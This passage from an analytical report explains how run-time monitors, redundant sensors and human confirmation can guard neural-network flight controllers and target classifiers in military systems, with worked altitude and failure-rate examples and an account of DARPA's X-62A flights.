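Developers can also choose networks that are easier to verify. Kuper and colleagues found that networks with many small layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones, and that several small networks were easier than one large one. They acknowledge that a smaller network may be less accurate. That loss may be acceptable in a flight controller with a dozen inputs, but it is hard to justify in a detector that would miss more launchers in return for a proof about pixels.

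### Taking control before a limit is broken

In run-time assurance, a monitor watches the aircraft and hands control to a trusted backup before the network can break a safety limit. This method does not require a proof about the network. The backup can be simple enough for engineers to verify by ordinary methods, since it may only need to level the wings and climb.

Suppose an aircraft must stay above 150 metres. It is descending at 50 metres a second, the backup needs 300 metres of height to stop the descent, and the monitor takes one second to react. The backup must take over at

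150 + 300 + (50 × 1) = 500 metres

If the monitor waited until 400 metres to take over, the aircraft would sink to 50 metres before it began to climb. If the altimeter could read 30 metres too high, the monitor would have to take over at 530 metres.

The height needed for recovery grows with the square of the descent rate if the backup pulls up with constant force. With the same force as in the example, the results are:

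| Descent rate | Height lost while the monitor reacts | Height needed to recover | Backup takes over at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 metres a second | 20 metres | 48 metres | 218 metres |
| 50 metres a second | 50 metres | 300 metres | 500 metres |
| 100 metres a second | 100 metres | 1,200 metres | 1,450 metres |

A monitor with one fixed takeover height would therefore either act too late in a steep dive or prevent the aircraft from flying low. The 500-metre figure also assumes that the network does not steepen the dive during the monitor's one-second delay, but the designer has to plan for the worst command the network could give. If the network increased the descent rate steadily from 50 to 60 metres a second, the aircraft would lose 55 metres during the delay and need another 432 to recover, so the backup would have to take over at 637 metres.

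Under these assumptions, the aircraft stays above the 150-metre altitude limit whatever the network does, even if an enemy has fooled it, retraining has changed it, and nobody can interpret its weights. This answers all three objections to neural networks for that one limit.

Aircraft already use this idea to protect human pilots. Since 2014, US F-16s have carried a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, which is good evidence that automatic takeover can work in service.

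Engineers have applied the same design to neural networks that guide vehicles on the ground. He and Schumann, in work from NASA's Ames Research Center, describe a monitor for a network that uses a camera to guide an uncrewed aircraft along the centre of a runway. Collins Aerospace's slides, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), show a network trained only on afternoon images operating at noon. The monitor slowed or halted the vehicle when it predicted that the vehicle would stray too far from its line. The slides also propose using several different monitors, so that the vehicle does not have to stop whenever one is unavailable.

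Run-time assurance still depends on accurate measurements, so an enemy who can falsify the altimeter reading or the satellite position can mislead the monitor as well as the network. An enemy may also benefit from just triggering the backup. If a painted pattern makes the network dive, the monitor will save the aircraft, but the aircraft may abandon its attack every time.

The backup also needs a safe action to take. An aircraft at 500 metres can usually climb, but a boat that stops in a shipping lane may cause a collision. The National Academies committee on safety-critical machine learning notes that engineers have put mathematical guardrails around learned controllers, but says most robotics problems are too complex for these guardrails.

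### Neural agents in a modified F-16

The most prominent test of networks under this kind of supervision is DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which also ran the simulated contest that Heron Systems won in 2020. The programme used the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force had modified so that experimental software could fly it. From December 2022 to September 2023, agents trained by trial and error in simulators flew the X-62A on 21 test flights. DARPA reported in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights.

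In September 2023 the agents flew close-range dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. They began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to head-on passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the agents off. DARPA said they did not need to do so during the dogfights, but it did not publish the score.

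The tests show that learned controllers can handle a real fighter in violent manoeuvres, and that engineers can change such software quickly without losing the aircraft. They provide little evidence about how often the agents would fail. Even if all 21 flights had used identical software and none had failed, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate would be about 13 per cent per flight. Because the software kept changing, the evidence for the final version is weaker still.

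The safety pilots were also a backup that an uncrewed aircraft would not have. The agents did not have to pick out their opponent in a camera image, so the dogfights tested control and tactics but not target recognition.

Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A while software controlled it in May 2024, and DARPA began another programme, on longer-range combat. The Air Force has since moved on to uncrewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it was integrating Collins Aerospace's mission software on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44A. These aircraft will need automatic safeguards in place of the pilots who sat in the X-62A.

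### A tank or a bus

An altitude monitor can rely on an altimeter, which measures height independently of the network, but no instrument measures whether an object is a tank. If the network labels a bus as a tank, a monitor can detect the mistake only by recognising the bus. Recognising objects is the network's task, and a monitor that did it well enough to correct every mistake could replace the network.

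Zhao and colleagues describe a version of run-time assurance for recognition, in which a simpler classifier takes over when the main one has low confidence. Engineers can make the simpler classifier small enough to verify, but it would probably be less accurate on difficult pictures, which are the ones it would receive. The takeover also depends on the main classifier's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. The Air Force's missile-recognition program was overconfident, so it would seldom have triggered the takeover.

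A separate detector could look for unfamiliar inputs instead. The trade magazine Lab Manager quotes Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, as saying that machine learning systems "tend to fail when they encounter novelty" and that automated and human processes must detect it. A detector would help with a new sensor or a strange viewing angle, but much less against an adaptive attack.

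Engineers can still limit the consequences of a wrong label with rules based on measurable quantities. A weapon could be programmed not to fire outside an approved area, within 500 metres of a listed hospital, or after a set time. It could also be programmed to reject any "tank" that is travelling at 120 kilometres an hour or is only two metres long. These rules would have prevented some mistakes, and people can verify them. But a bus mislabelled as a tank could still pass all of them if it drove slowly through the approved area.

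The safe action is also less obvious than in flight. Holding fire protects the bus, and for an attack drone it may mean only a wasted mission. For a ship's air-defence system, holding fire when the contact is a missile could kill the crew.

### Several sensors and several networks

Redundancy can provide an independent check that a single monitor cannot. For example, radar can provide a check when a printed pattern fools a camera. The benefit depends on how often the two sensors fail together.

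Let *p* be the failure rate of each channel, and let β be the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting both. The chance that both fail is roughly

β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

For two channels that each fail once in a thousand cases, the result changes quickly:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 9,900 |
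| 50 per cent | 1 in 2,000 |

If one failure in ten has a common cause, redundancy loses 99 per cent of its benefit. For example, a tank behind a building is hidden from both camera and radar, and a fault in the software that combines their data affects both.

Two similar networks that share a camera are much less independent than two sensors. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, each copy of ResNet-50 got about 24 per cent of ordinary images wrong, and two copies gave different labels to 16 per cent. One copy was therefore right and the other wrong on at most 16 per cent of images, so both were wrong on at least 16 per cent, which is at least two-thirds of each copy's mistakes. An attacker can raise that share with a pattern designed to fool both.

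A different kind of classifier might share fewer mistakes with the network, so non-neural learners may be more useful alongside the network than as a replacement for it. But attacks can transfer between different kinds of model, so a developer would have to measure how often the two fail together, with and without an attacker.

The designer also has to decide what happens when the channels disagree. Suppose a camera and a radar each detect 95 per cent of targets and mistake 5 per cent of other objects for targets, with independent errors. If the weapon fires only when both report a target, the false report rate falls to 0.25 per cent, but the system detects only about 90 per cent of targets. If either report is enough, it detects 99.75 per cent of targets, but the false report rate rises to almost 10 per cent. An attack drone near civilians should require both reports, while a system that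 only warns a crew of incoming missiles might accept either one.

### Asking a person to confirm

Human confirmation is the most direct way to catch a wrong label, because a person can recognise a mislabelled bus when an altimeter or speed limit would not reveal the error. It works best when the person sees the original picture, has another source of information and has time to look. It is weaker when operators trust the software too much, and it cannot find targets that the network never reported.

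Time is often the main limit on human checking. The detector in the earlier survey of 10,000 objects raised 590 alarms. At 20 seconds each, an operator would need more than three hours to check them, and by then many of the vehicles would have moved. Adding drones makes this worse, and the National Academies committee cites studies in which human monitoring broke down as tasks became more complex and each person supervised more robots.

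An armed force could require two sensors to agree before an alarm reaches the operator. If their errors are independent and 100 of the 10,000 objects are real targets, the error rates above would leave about 90 correct alarms and 25 false ones. The operator could check all 115 in less than 40 minutes, but the system would miss about five more targets than with one sensor. No operator can check the alarms of a drone that has lost its radio link, so its designer has to choose in advance whether it holds fire or acts on the network's label alone.
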